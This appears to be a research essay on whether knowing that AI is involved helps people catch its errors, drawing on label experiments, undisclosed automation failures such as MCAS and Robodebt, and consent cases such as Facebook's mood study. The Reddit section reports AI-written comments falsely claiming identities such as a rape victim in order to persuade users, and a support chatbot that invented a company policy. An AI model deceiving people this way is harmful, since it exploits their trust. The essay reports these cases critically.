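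A more prominent label did affect where reviewers looked. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code. The researchers labelled some sections as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers looked longer at these sections, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed inspection. The label came with coloured highlighting, which may have attracted attention by itself. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more of them.

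The main evidence that knowing about the AI helps people correct its errors comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 28 people at a university, mostly students, to find and repair mistakes in Java programs generated by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Half of the participants knew that Copilot had generated the code. The others often failed to recognise it as AI-generated. Those who knew searched more, reported a heavier mental workload and repaired the code better.

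With 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers could have influenced the result. The informed group also used Copilot more during the repairs, which may explain some of their success.

| Experiment | Compared with the AI label | Suspicion | Checking | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Human label | Higher among radiologists | Not measured | No clear difference |
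| Nahar and colleagues | Human label | Higher | More time | Better |
| Nahar and colleagues | No label | No clear difference | No separate result | No clear difference |
| Butler and colleagues | "Did not use AI" | No clear difference | Same number of comments | Not measured |
| Khojah and colleagues | No label | Not measured | Longer looking | Not measured |
| Tang and colleagues | No information | Not measured | More searching | Better |

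Knowing that AI is involved sometimes makes people more suspicious and leads them to put more effort into checking, but there is little evidence that they correct more errors as a result. In one large experiment, the AI label's best result came from a comparison with a human label, and that advantage disappeared when the AI label was compared with no label.

General warnings can also fail to help people catch specific errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. In a third study, the people who relied most on a chatbot's planted misinformation sometimes hesitated before accepting it.

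People who suspect an error can correct it only if they have some way to check. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study had the code and a description of what it should do, physicians had the X-ray, and readers of a bad argument had the argument itself. Cursor's customers had only Sam's word that the login policy existed. Even if they had known Sam was a chatbot, they would have needed a published policy or a human employee to confirm their doubts.

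Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than explanations do. This may be because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it seem complete without adding anything a user could test. Jackson and colleagues found three medical studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

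### Knowing which mistakes to look for

Awareness could also help by changing what people check. All of Tang and colleagues' participants knew that their task was to find faults, but knowing about Copilot may have helped the informed group anticipate what kind. Tang and colleagues describe AI-generated code as strong in syntax but weak in logic, so a reviewer who knows its source can focus less on punctuation and more on whether the program does the right thing. Twelve of Khojah and colleagues' 32 reviewers judged the labelled code by different criteria, for example by paying more attention to its logic, but their success at finding faults is unknown.

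Outside programming, a user who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer might check its citations, figures or company rules more carefully, since a model can invent these in fluent prose. Knowing where mistakes are easily missed seems to matter. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality lay in a part of the chest that readers often overlook, and physicians needed to know this to catch the error.

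An AI label helps only users who already know how AI tends to fail, because the label doesn't include that information. Blanchard and colleagues report a study in which people detected more of an AI system's errors, in three different kinds of task, when researchers told them where it tended to go wrong. But more detail can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall but made them worse when its certainty was high.

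None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested whether people check riskier types of content more carefully. To test directly whether knowing about the AI helps people catch its errors, researchers could plant mistakes typical of AI, such as an invented policy, alongside mistakes typical of people, such as a slip in copying a number, and vary only whether the text is labeled as AI-generated. If knowing helps people decide what to look for, those who see the label should find more of the invented policies but not more of the copying slips. Researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve, because users who learned to look for an older model's mistakes could miss those of a newer one.

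## How faults in undisclosed automated systems came to light

Outside experiments, where researchers plant the errors themselves, someone has to discover a system's faults. The fullest records of how this happens come from official inquiries, audits and court cases. The systems described here used automation much simpler than today's AI models, but the people affected had much the same problem as users of hidden AI, because they felt the effects of a system without knowing that it existed or how it worked.

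### Software that pilots had never heard of

Boeing's 737 MAX entered commercial service in May 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty reading could set it off.

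Most pilots did not know about MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains why. In March 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing had described the software to Southwest Airlines on two slides of a 2014 presentation, but nobody passed this on to Southwest's pilots.

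On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, and MCAS forced the nose down while the crew tried to hold it up. A third pilot travelling in the flight deck told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several instrument warnings in the maintenance log, but not the nose-down movements or the use of the switches.

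The next day, different pilots flew the same plane out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, the Indonesian investigators believed the earlier captain's log entry was incomplete because he had not understood how the failures were connected. They also thought the next crew may not have known the problem could recur. The investigators listed the missing entries among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

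Boeing and the FAA initially put much of the blame on the pilots. Within nine days of the crash, both issued safety notices that described the symptoms and referred crews to an existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser. Neither notice mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later said that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She argued that pilots needed to know how the software used its sensor, because an MCAS failure looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made it harder to diagnose.

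Airlines pressed Boeing for more information, and on 10 November it sent them a description of MCAS. The vast majority of crews had not heard of it before. Later that month, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a trained pilot was part of the system, in effect the backup if the software failed. A union official replied, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane."

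Four months after Boeing's message, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators then grounded the aircraft. Disclosure had not been enough to prevent the second crash. MCAS still relied on one sensor, and in January 2019 Boeing was proposing that pilots needed only written material about it, with no simulator practice. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to a simulated failure and had called the result "catastrophic". These crews were highly trained and therefore better prepared to step in than almost any ordinary user.

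### A computer that accused people of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The system replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS decided who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud.

FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, spent about a year reporting on innocent people whom the agency had accused and fined tens of thousands of dollars. In April 2016 it covered a state audit that found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. People could therefore know they were innocent without knowing what to rebut. It is unclear how many realised that a computer had made the decision, but someone who received a single letter could easily have blamed a careless clerk or a mistake on their own form.

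The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting a computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review made public in December 2016 found 93% of the computer's decisions had been wrong. In May 2017, the agency announced that it was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked that year (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The rate was probably lower because employees had taken some part in these decisions. If so, human involvement helped, but almost half of the decisions checked were still wrong.

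Getting money back took much longer. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants brought a class action, alleging that the agency had violated their right to due process (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). A 2019 ruling limited the case to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, so anyone who had started paying during the system's first 17 months was too late to join (State of Michigan, 2022). In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024), an average of about $6,700 each.

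### A scheme that outlived its exposure

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax office records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and demanded repayment where the two appeared not to match. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's income evenly over a period even if their earnings had varied widely from week to week.

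Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging the annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they truthfully reported no income. An expert report for the later inquiry, described in The Conversation, found that students and people without standard full-time hours were especially unlikely to fit the assumption of steady earnings.

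The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Recipients told the inquiry they were afraid when the notices and debt collectors arrived. Because a demand could concern work done years earlier, even people who had reported everything correctly might have doubted their own records.

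Unlike MCAS, Robodebt did not stay hidden for long. The financial regulator APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), describes heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. The government still kept it until November 2019. In that time, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and several oversight agencies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

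The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, concluded that averaging had produced inaccurate results. In a preface published in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal. The Standard reported that her inquiry recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions.

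### Hotel guests who could not give a zero

Booking.com guests discovered that the lowest possible hotel score was 2.5 out of 10. They had rated six things, such as cleanliness and staff, by choosing from four smiley faces worth 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points, which the site averaged. *Online travel review rating scales and effects on hotel scoring and competitiveness* notes that customers did not know the scale when they rated hotels.

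This flattered bad hotels most. If the four faces had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, as guests might have expected, a hotel that deserved a score of *s* would have appeared on the site with

2.5 + 0.75*s*

*Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared ratings of 803 hotels on three sites. Booking.com's scores were up to 37% higher than the others, particularly for low- and medium-quality hotels. The pattern was similar to one in which a hotel that deserved 2 would show 4, while one that deserved 8 would show 8.5.

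The researchers also analysed reviews by 162 guests who had discovered the problem on their own. Most had no reason to look for it until they tried to give a terrible hotel the lowest mark and saw a higher number appear. Many then used their reviews to warn other travellers about the scoring. Some tried to work out the formula, and others tried to offset its effect by adjusting their ratings.

Users can discover a real fault but overestimate it. In a forum thread, *Booking.com way over rates hotels*, one traveller posting their first bad review found that the minimum score was 2.5. They thought the scale ended at 5 and concluded that the worst possible score was average. Another traveller corrected them from experience, replying that guests' ratings went up to 10.

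Booking.com later let guests choose an overall score from 1 to 10. Shen and colleagues think this was probably an indirect result of the guests' efforts. But the company's announcement to hotels, copied in *Major changes to review scoring method on Booking com*, thanked them for their feedback and mentioned their concerns about fairness. Hotels pay Booking.com commission, so the company may have listened to them more than to guests. It is therefore uncertain whether the guests who found the fault also got it fixed.

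### How everyday auditing works

The Booking.com case is one of 15 examples that Shen and colleagues use to explain everyday algorithm auditing, in which users investigate a system's faults themselves. These audits usually begin by accident during normal use. Ideally, users then test each possible explanation for a fault by changing one thing at a time.

In the Twitter cropping case, a user posted long pictures with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that his red tie might be the cause, so the user swapped the two men's ties. The preview still showed McConnell, which counted against that explanation. The user needed only control over the input and a visible result to run these tests, without access to the code.

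Some faults are obvious from a single example, such as Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas". Shen and colleagues call finding such faults instance-based auditing. Comparison-based auditing is necessary when each result looks acceptable on its own. One Apple Card customer, for instance, found that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had a higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Either of them would have had little to question if they had seen only their own limit, as would an Instacart customer who saw only their own price for eggs.

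Shen and colleagues argue that users can do this work whether or not they understand the underlying algorithm. The argument is convincing about technical expertise, but users must suspect a system before they can test it. The people in these examples knew they were using a platform that cropped, scored or sorted things, and some were already alert to possible faults. The man who started the Twitter audit had been posting about a Zoom feature that failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Small business owners began to suspect the review site Yelp when good reviews disappeared after they declined to buy advertising. Some of these folk theories were probably wrong, but they concerned the software, whereas a Michigan claimant who blamed a clerk would have had no reason to test any software.

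People also need a way to find one another. Yelp had discussion forums, where owners compared what had happened to their reviews. Booking.com had none, so guests could reach one another only through hotel reviews. The attention a fault receives depends on more than the strength of the evidence. The Yelp users never proved their suspicion, and their nearly 700 lawsuits failed, while the Booking.com guests were right but received little publicity. In 2019, another user complained that Twitter's cropping software had cut off two women's heads but left two men's in the picture, but few people joined in and the complaint had little impact.

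### Can institutions do the work instead?

People can contest a wrong result without knowing what produced it. For example, a customer can dispute a bill that is too high, whether a clerk or a computer calculated it. Regulators, auditors and journalists can then look for the cause, using records and expertise that ordinary users don't have.

The cases partly support this. The third pilot on the first Lion Air flight almost certainly knew nothing about MCAS, but still knew which switches would stop the movement. Australians could win at a tribunal by showing that they did not owe the money. But no single claimant in Michigan could have found out that 93% of the computer's fraud decisions were wrong, and no shopper acting alone could have gathered the Instacart prices.

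Institutions can also spot problems in material that is already public. Which?, a British consumer group, found a holiday let in Montenegro that Booking.com rated 6.4, or "pleasant". The site put the reviews it judged "most relevant" first, and the top two were positive. Sorting by date showed that 10 of the last 12 reviewers were furious, with some calling the let a scam. Booking.com initially replied that customers could change the order themselves, which helps only those who suspect the default order. After pressure from Which?, Booking.com told users that it would change the system.

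But Which? could see the pattern only because cheated guests had written reviews. Institutions often depend on users in this way. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months checking its image-captioning system for gender and racial bias, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites other research in which users found harmful behaviour that expert-led audits had missed.

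Complaints are less useful if everyone treats each one as an isolated mistake. Suppose a program sends out 10,000 wrong bills, 2% of recipients complain, and 50 local offices share the complaints equally. Each office receives four. If staff assume these are typing errors and correct them, the 200 complainants are satisfied and nobody has much reason to investigate further, but the other 9,800 people still owe the money. Similarly, the Lion Air crew solved the problem for their own flight, but their log was incomplete, so the next crew did not learn what they had done.

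In Robodebt, by contrast, the pattern was public by the end of 2016, but each successful appeal still corrected only one person's debt. The first section's calculation, in which one success among 100 users could fix a fault for everyone, does not apply when an operator can lose repeated cases without changing its system. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the inquiry also made damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies that could have protected recipients.

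Regulators may also know too little about a system. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 but did not analyse its MCAS software in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. The agency did not fully understand how the software worked until then, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| System | In use from | Fault or criticism public | Stopped or changed |
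|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | May 2017 | November 2018 | March 2019 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015 | August 2015 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | End of 2016 | November 2019 |
| Booking.com scoring | Unknown | By April 2016 | By 2021 |

People can sometimes get their own case corrected without knowing that automation is involved, and institutions are usually better at establishing the cause. But when users don't know about the system, faults can take longer to find, and people who do not complain may never have their cases corrected. Knowing about the system would have helped most with MCAS, where the first crew could have described the fault properly, and with MiDAS, where claimants who suspected a computer would have had reason to look for others in the same position. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because the government kept the scheme going long after critics had exposed it. Recipients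 mainly needed an institution that could stop the whole scheme.

### Faults that nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because each fault left visible evidence: a crash, a demand for money or a number on a screen. Shen and colleagues chose their cases in a similar way, starting with prominent examples they already knew and then searching news and social media for more. Neither sample can show what share of faults people discover, and both probably make users and institutions look better at finding faults than they are.

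Faults that deny people something are likely to be underrepresented among known cases. A wrongly accused claimant gets a letter, but a job applicant whom software wrongly screens out may hear nothing. Small systems are probably missing too. Robodebt affected more than 400,000 people and led to a royal commission, which would be unlikely for a program that wronged 400.

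## Consent when people do not know AI is being used

Consent is a form of user oversight that can work before anything goes wrong, as long as someone asks users first. People who refuse to deal with an AI system do not have to catch its mistakes.

Informed consent is usually said to require information, comprehension and voluntariness. *Laying the groundwork* uses these three concepts to discuss the Facebook experiment described below. Consent also requires a real option to refuse. If a patient cannot be treated without signing a form, the signature is hardly a free choice, even if the hospital puts no pressure on the patient to sign.

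People who don't know AI is being used lack the information that the other elements of consent depend on. They cannot understand or refuse a system they don't know about. A signed form does not solve the problem, because people agree only to what they think it covers.

People may consent to the use of their data, to having software make decisions about them, to talking with a machine, or to taking part in an experiment. Agreeing to one of these does not mean agreeing to the others. A patient may let a clinic store their scans without accepting that software decides who is treated first. Someone may be happy to discuss a phone bill with a chatbot but not a bereavement. Neither has agreed to take part in an experiment, which may not benefit them.

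### Facebook's week of altered feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook removed some emotional posts from people's feeds to see whether this would change their moods. The experiment covered 689,003 people, including control groups who lost posts at random. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each such post then had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, though it stayed on the friend's own page. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in every thousand they wrote.

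When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014, they wrote that everyone had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". The policy was weak support for this claim because, according to EPIC, an American privacy group, the version in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added the word four months after the experiment began. The company replied that users had consented through the policy whether or not it used that word, as Vincent (2014) reported in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

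Even the later wording would not have been enough for informed consent. The Conversation's *Consent and ethics in Facebook's emotional manipulation study* separates access to people's data from manipulation of their feeds, and the added clause covered only what Facebook could do with information it received. The US rules for research on people (the Common Rule) also require researchers to describe a study's purpose, duration and risks. The medical blog GeriPal pointed out that clicking "Agree" on general terms does not meet this standard. Many users could not have understood the experiment from the policy, since most of the Facebook users interviewed in Illinois did not know that the site filtered their feeds.

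The study also did not go through the usual ethics review. Two of its three authors had been at Cornell University, which decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, the editor who handled the paper told The Atlantic she understood that Cornell had treated the data as already existing. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that users might not have been able to give informed consent or opt out.

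*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* notes that scholars disagreed about whether the experiment was acceptable. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended it, arguing that Facebook filters feeds all the time, with unknown emotional effects, so it should be encouraged to measure them. This is a reasonable argument that the experiment added little risk, but it does not show that users consented. It also raises the question of whether they had ever consented to the ordinary filtering.

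### Invented people on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The forum's rules ban AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments without telling anyone. Their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software picked suitable posts and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the system. AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout contest, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of 10 minutes to 3 hours. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

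| Version | What the AI worked from | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% |
| Community style | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comparison | Not applicable | 3% |

The results are less certain than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others were later deleted. A delta is also easy to give and may not reflect a lasting change of mind. The difference between the personalised and generic versions is well within the margin of error, so profiling people without their permission had no clear benefit.

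The researchers had an AI model profile members by reading up to 100 of each person's past posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers told the model these users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though the users had done neither.

Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit later allowed moderators to release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 42.9%, the writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Almost two thirds appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. An AI model coded the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors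 in the 100 identity judgements they checked, so the percentages are good estimates rather than exact counts.

These claims of personal experience made the missing disclosure more serious. Readers can check an argument about teachers' pay no matter who wrote it, but they have to take a stranger's account of surviving abuse on trust. If they had known that AI wrote the comments, they would have known that nobody had lived through the events described.

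The researchers who posted AI-generated comments on Reddit said that members never raised the possibility that the comments came from AI. They told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, more than a month of exchanges followed before the moderators informed the community on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

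The university first told the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It then said that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. That advice was not binding, although the researchers wrote in their summary that the committee had approved the study. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers issued a full apology and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

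Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company also improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The forum's community had already refused AI comments by making a rule against them. This makes it hard to presume that its members would have agreed, even if one could argue that people who debate anonymous strangers accept the risk that some are lying.

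Another team, which used bots to reply to climate change denial on Reddit, compromised by identifying the accounts as research bots in their profiles but not in each comment. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) acknowledges that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots. A profile notice only informs people who are curious enough to click on the account's name.

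### What Koko's users knew

Koko is a mental health service whose users support one another. In October 2022 it briefly let people who were writing replies request a draft from "Koko Bot", which was powered by OpenAI's GPT-3. They could edit, send or reject the draft. The trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. In January 2023 co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress.

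Morris said he had been misunderstood. He explained in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that "people" in his original tweet meant himself and his team. Users had been told about the bot when they joined, and its messages carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also tweeted that the feature was opt-in and everyone knew about it, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes users disliking the messages once they knew a bot was involved, which matches his original tweet but not his correction.

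If Morris's account is right, the AI was not hidden as it was in the Reddit experiment, because the people who asked for a draft knew about the bot and the recipients had a note saying that it helped write the message. But being told this is different from agreeing to take part in a test of whether such messages work. The trial had no ethics board review. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that Morris said consent was unnecessary because users had signed the standard agreement. Facebook made much the same argument.

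The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that services should "overly disclose" such experiments because people seeking this kind of help are vulnerable. Their vulnerability also makes it harder to refuse, since a person in crisis may accept whatever support is offered, even if they would prefer a message someone wrote without AI.

### What patients want to know

Doctors do not usually discuss tools such as automatic heart-trace readers with patients, even though these tools affect treatment. But surveys suggest that many patients would want to be told about AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and that 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

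People who want to know whether AI is being used do not necessarily want to refuse it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care and 71.4% preferred facilities that used it. These patients would also need to know where AI is in use to act on their preference.

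Messages from a doctor's office are harder for patients to judge, because a reply from AI looks like any other. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed replies to imaginary patients to 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies that AI had written than with those a human had written. But when they were told that AI was the author, they were 0.13 points less satisfied than when told it was a human, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when told nothing.

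Messages labeled as human-written and messages with no label received similar ratings, perhaps because patients assume that a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that sends AI-written messages without saying so leads its patients to believe a person wrote them, even though it never claims this.

The wording of a notice can also mislead. When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five possible notices, the most popular said that "Dr. T." had written the message "with the support of automated tools". They may have preferred it because it made the AI's role sound small. The notice would be accurate for a message that a doctor wrote and software tidied up, but not for the AI replies in the study, which GPT-3.5 wrote and physicians changed only minimally.

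When software records a visit and drafts the doctor's notes, the patient should be asked to agree to both the recording and the drafting. A patient may consent to the recording without realising that AI will write part of their medical record. That matters for oversight because the patient was at the visit and could spot an invented symptom, but only if they know to read the notes.

### Must clinicians disclose every tool?

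Most ethicists who have written on the subject think clinicians must tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley (2025) disagrees in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He answers four arguments for disclosure and limits his own argument to tools that advise a clinician and do not change after approval.

One argument for telling patients about AI is that the tools can be biased or work badly in a new hospital, so patients should decide whether to accept the risk. Hatherley replies that a hospital should not use an unsafe tool at all, or should give it only a narrow role. Asking patients to accept the risk would shift responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer. Clinicians also have biases, and nobody expects them to list these for each patient.

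The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI because they can have rational concerns about its effect on society. Hatherley objects that this reasoning would also let patients refuse any other practice that raised such concerns, including the way insurers manage care. A hospital whose scanners all contain machine learning may also have no alternative to offer.

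In law, doctors must disclose material information, meaning what a reasonable patient would consider relevant to the decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that AI use is material because many patients would change their decision if they knew about it. Hatherley compares AI advice to a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, which doctors draw on without telling patients. He adds that patients' preferences alone cannot settle what doctors must disclose, because in a homophobic society many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay.

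One concern is autonomy, because an AI tool can favour outcomes that a patient does not. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, put length of life ahead of quality of life. Hatherley replies that a clinician who understands this can still discuss all the options with the patient, and that a textbook may contain similar value judgements.

Hatherley's reply on risk is persuasive, because a warning does not make a bad tool safe. But his argument depends heavily on clinicians being able to correct the tool. He suggests that experts tend to distrust algorithms, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often followed wrong advice even when they thought it came from AI. Patients may also need to know about a tool to protect themselves. If two doctors use the same software, the second opinion is less independent, and a patient who knows this can ask for a doctor who will assess them without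 it.

Some experts take a middle position. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford think disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients or erode their trust. An ethicist quoted by Kusterbeck would involve patients more when the AI poses more risk, but would also consider how long formal consent takes.

The case for disclosure is strongest when a tool changes who is responsible for the patient's care. If a chatbot answers a medical question and no clinician reads the reply, the patient loses a safeguard they probably assume is there. Hatherley's argument does not apply here, because it concerns tools that only advise. The White House's non-binding 2022 AI Bill of Rights went much further, advising that people should know about an automated system even when it is only one factor in a decision.

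### Whether a notice produces consent

A notice can formally satisfy the information requirement without informing anyone. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

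People can know roughly what they are agreeing to without reading the terms. *Who Tweets?* describes a pilot survey of 255 people in which 73% knew that accepting a site's terms let third parties see some of their information. But this general knowledge covers only familiar practices, and a Facebook user would not have known from it about an experiment on their mood.

Reading more carefully may not help much either. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's mood experiment violate research ethics?* argues that terms of service cannot usually replace consent forms, because consent forms are meant to be clear and even lawyers struggle with terms of service. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* likewise describes medical forms as so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. Clinics also tend to present these forms when patients arrive, and patients must accept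 everything or go without care there.

Adding a line about AI to such a form would not give patients a choice, but it could help them oversee the system. A patient who knows that software read their scan can ask whether a radiologist also looked at it. A notice can therefore be worth giving even when it does not produce consent, as long as nobody treats it as permission.

Organisations sometimes presume that people would agree if asked. The mixed reactions of the Illinois Facebook users to the feed's filter showed that this is true of only some people. In the e-book experiment, some buyers gave up their book once they learned about the sponsorship.

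Those buyers could return the book. Asking for consent afterwards works less well when people cannot undo what they did, such as telling an invented abuse survivor about their own experience. Researchers who study misinformation often hide a study's exact purpose until the end, but Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who work in this field, write in an article cited by Swissinfo that people should know from the start that they are taking part in research and should explicitly agree to the use of their data.

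Researchers can also consult a community before they start, as *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* proposes. The r/ChangeMyView moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked beforehand, and had helped with other studies. If consulted, they could have refused on members' behalf, or asked for a version of the study in which volunteers knew that some of the accounts they debated might be AI. Their agreement could not have replaced each member's consent, particularly for profiling or for invented stories of trauma.

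## What disclosure laws require and whether the notice reaches people

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView could ban undisclosed AI only in their own forum. Governments can require disclosure much more widely through disclosure mandates, which are laws and binding rules. But each mandate covers only certain uses of AI, and even when a mandate applies, people may never see the notice.

### The EU's four duties

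Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four duties, and breaking them can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| What the duty covers | Who must act | What people receive | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that interacts directly with people | The provider, which supplies the system under its own name | A notice by the start of the first interaction | Obvious AI |
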